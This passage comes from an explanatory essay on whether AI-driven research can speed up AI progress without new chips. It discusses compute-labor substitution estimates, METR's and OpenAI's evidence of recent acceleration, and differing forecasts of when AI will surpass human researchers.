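As labor grows, 0.5/*L* shrinks toward zero but 0.5/*K* stays the same, so research effort approaches 2*K* and can't go higher. The table shows what happens when only labor grows, starting with one unit each of labor and computing power.

| *σ* | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
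| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | 320,000 | None |

A value of 0.8 instead of 0.5 raises the limit from 2 to 16. So even if computing power eventually limits software research, AI might speed it up a great deal first.

Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period. If companies responded by buying far more computing power per researcher, the two are probably easy to substitute for each other. This method gave a *σ* of 2.58.

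The estimate of *σ* fell to −0.10 when computing power was measured by the number of large experiments it could run. A test on a model almost as big as the best available one needs more computing power every year, and its cost rose faster than wages. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

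The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one-third of the computing power used for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments used about nine times as much computing as its final training runs in 2024. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't change the estimate of *σ*, but a ratio that shifted over the years could. The data also end before AI did much research, so they are weak evidence of what a million AI researchers could do.

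Researchers can also learn about large models by testing small ones. With the computing power for one full-size experiment, they could run 1,000 experiments at a thousandth of the size. Human researchers already do this, so it doesn't by itself remove the limit. But if AI became better at predicting how large models behave from tests on small ones, the same chips would support more useful experiments each year. This seems the most promising way around a shortage of computing power, although some effects might appear only at full size.

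### Later estimates

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimates inconclusive. They measure the feedback more directly, by estimating how much research productivity rises with a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests. In their model, progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips if each extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared, based largely on how much faster engineers say they work.

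By that estimate, AI progress in September 2026 still depended on growth in outside inputs such as computing power. The 9% figure is uncertain and has been rising. If it reached 15%, acceleration could begin without any new chips, but it might not last.

A burst of progress could end because AI improves only part of the software. If two processes each use half of the computing power needed to train a model, and AI makes one of them need almost none, training becomes at most twice as efficient. Further gains have to come from the other process. AI may be especially good at improvements that are easy to test, such as running existing calculations faster, but slower at finding better model designs that take large experiments to check.

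*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines a related limit, the research tasks that people still have to do. In its model, more work on other tasks can't easily make up for these. Cheaper AI allows more copies to work on the tasks AI can already do, while more capable AI reduces the number of tasks left to people. The model explicitly excludes shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so acceleration in the model wouldn't show that AI progress can accelerate without more chips.

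### Has AI progress sped up without faster chips?

Recent evidence suggests that software progress has already accelerated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that METR found that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about test difficulty gave a range of 1.1 to 2.9.

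METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain the acceleration, though the public version of its report leaves out the evidence. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. If both judgments are right, AI is already speeding up its own development on chips that people mostly designed.

OpenAI's data show a sharper change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzed 13 of the company's models at the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's code, the models' log-perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Chip supply didn't grow seven times as fast in 2026, so something else must explain most of the change.

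AI-driven research may explain the fast progress of 2026, but LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, then released a model that combined two years of accumulated research with computing power that earlier pretraining runs had not used. At the current growth in chip sales, two years without larger runs would leave room for a 6.25-fold increase in pretraining compute. On this account, this progress depended partly on chips from earlier years, and pretraining should slow down again once OpenAI has caught up.

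The measurements are also incomplete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the data show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although later training made the newer model far more capable. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape may be an artifact of measurement. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's curve in December but notes that it also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

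METR's finding about Anthropic also has a rival explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models had a similar twofold speedup in 2024, when the company began training them to reason at length. Anthropic may have had the same speedup later. Its faster progress since late 2025 would then be a one-time speedup, and AI-driven research might have contributed little. METR's judgment carries some extra weight because it had access to internal evidence, but it also describes the 80% as a guess.

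### Forecasts and their assumptions about chips

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relied heavily on METR's Anthropic study when it shortened its forecasts in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predict that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

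They calculate that AI is now progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. METR's figures give roughly the same number, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which is added to 1. In August, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. They then extended current trends in several ways. Most of these gave 2027, but one based on how much faster employees say they work gave mid-2028.

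A 1.7-fold speedup is a lot if computing power is hard to replace. In the formula above, with a *σ* of 0.5, equal weights and no extra computing power, achieving it would take 5.7 times as much research labor, and no amount of labor could raise the speedup above 2. If AI-driven progress speeds up by more than that while computing power grows no faster than before, either *σ* is higher than 0.5 or computing power matters less than the equal weights imply.

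The forecast for 2027 doesn't require AI to design any chips. Even if an AI had produced a perfect design in November 2026, the chip wouldn't have shipped in volume until around November 2027. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that the group's main model uses effective compute, so better software can bring a milestone closer, as can more chips. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in training compute to hold back progress, before accounting for AI-driven research. By November, faster software progress had outweighed that concern.

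Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster, also expects software to improve before hardware. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He expects automated research to compress a great deal of progress into a single year. Few chips designed by the automated researchers could be in use within that year, so nearly all the gain would have to come from better use of chips already installed or on order. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel acknowledges that current models' limited ability to learn makes them less productive than their other skills suggest.

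Leading developers can also increase their computing power faster than the world's supply grows, by outbidding other buyers. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), Patel's August interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, explains that Anthropic and OpenAI can earn more from each chip than other buyers can. Suppose a developer's share of the world's AI computing power rose from 10% to 40% in two years while the total grew 2.5-fold a year. Its own computing power would grow 25-fold, or 5-fold a year. But its share could then rise by at most another factor of 2.5, to 100%, after which its computing power could grow no faster than the world total.

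The economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress. In a debate introduced in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a roughly 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that surpasses every human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil and colleagues had earlier studied how much progress extra software research brings, and Whitfill and Wu describe the evidence from that work as mixed.

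Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, was also cautious earlier in 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he wrote that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much. He also suggested watching the price of computing power. If software improves much faster than chip supply grows, each chip can do more valuable work, so companies should be willing to pay more to rent one. Todd saw signs that prices might be rising, though the shortages of memory and packaging could have the same effect.

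The role of chips depends heavily on which of these forecasts is right. If AI surpasses human experts in 2027 or 2028, it will run on hardware that people designed, and AI-designed chips will mostly affect what happens afterward. If full automation takes until 2040, there will be time for five more generations of chips even if each takes 30 months, and for about 13 if each takes a year. If chips became 1.44 times as fast each year, they would be more than 100 times as fast by 2040. If they became 2.5 times as fast each year, they would be about 150,000 times as fast, provided that physical limits and new process nodes allowed it.
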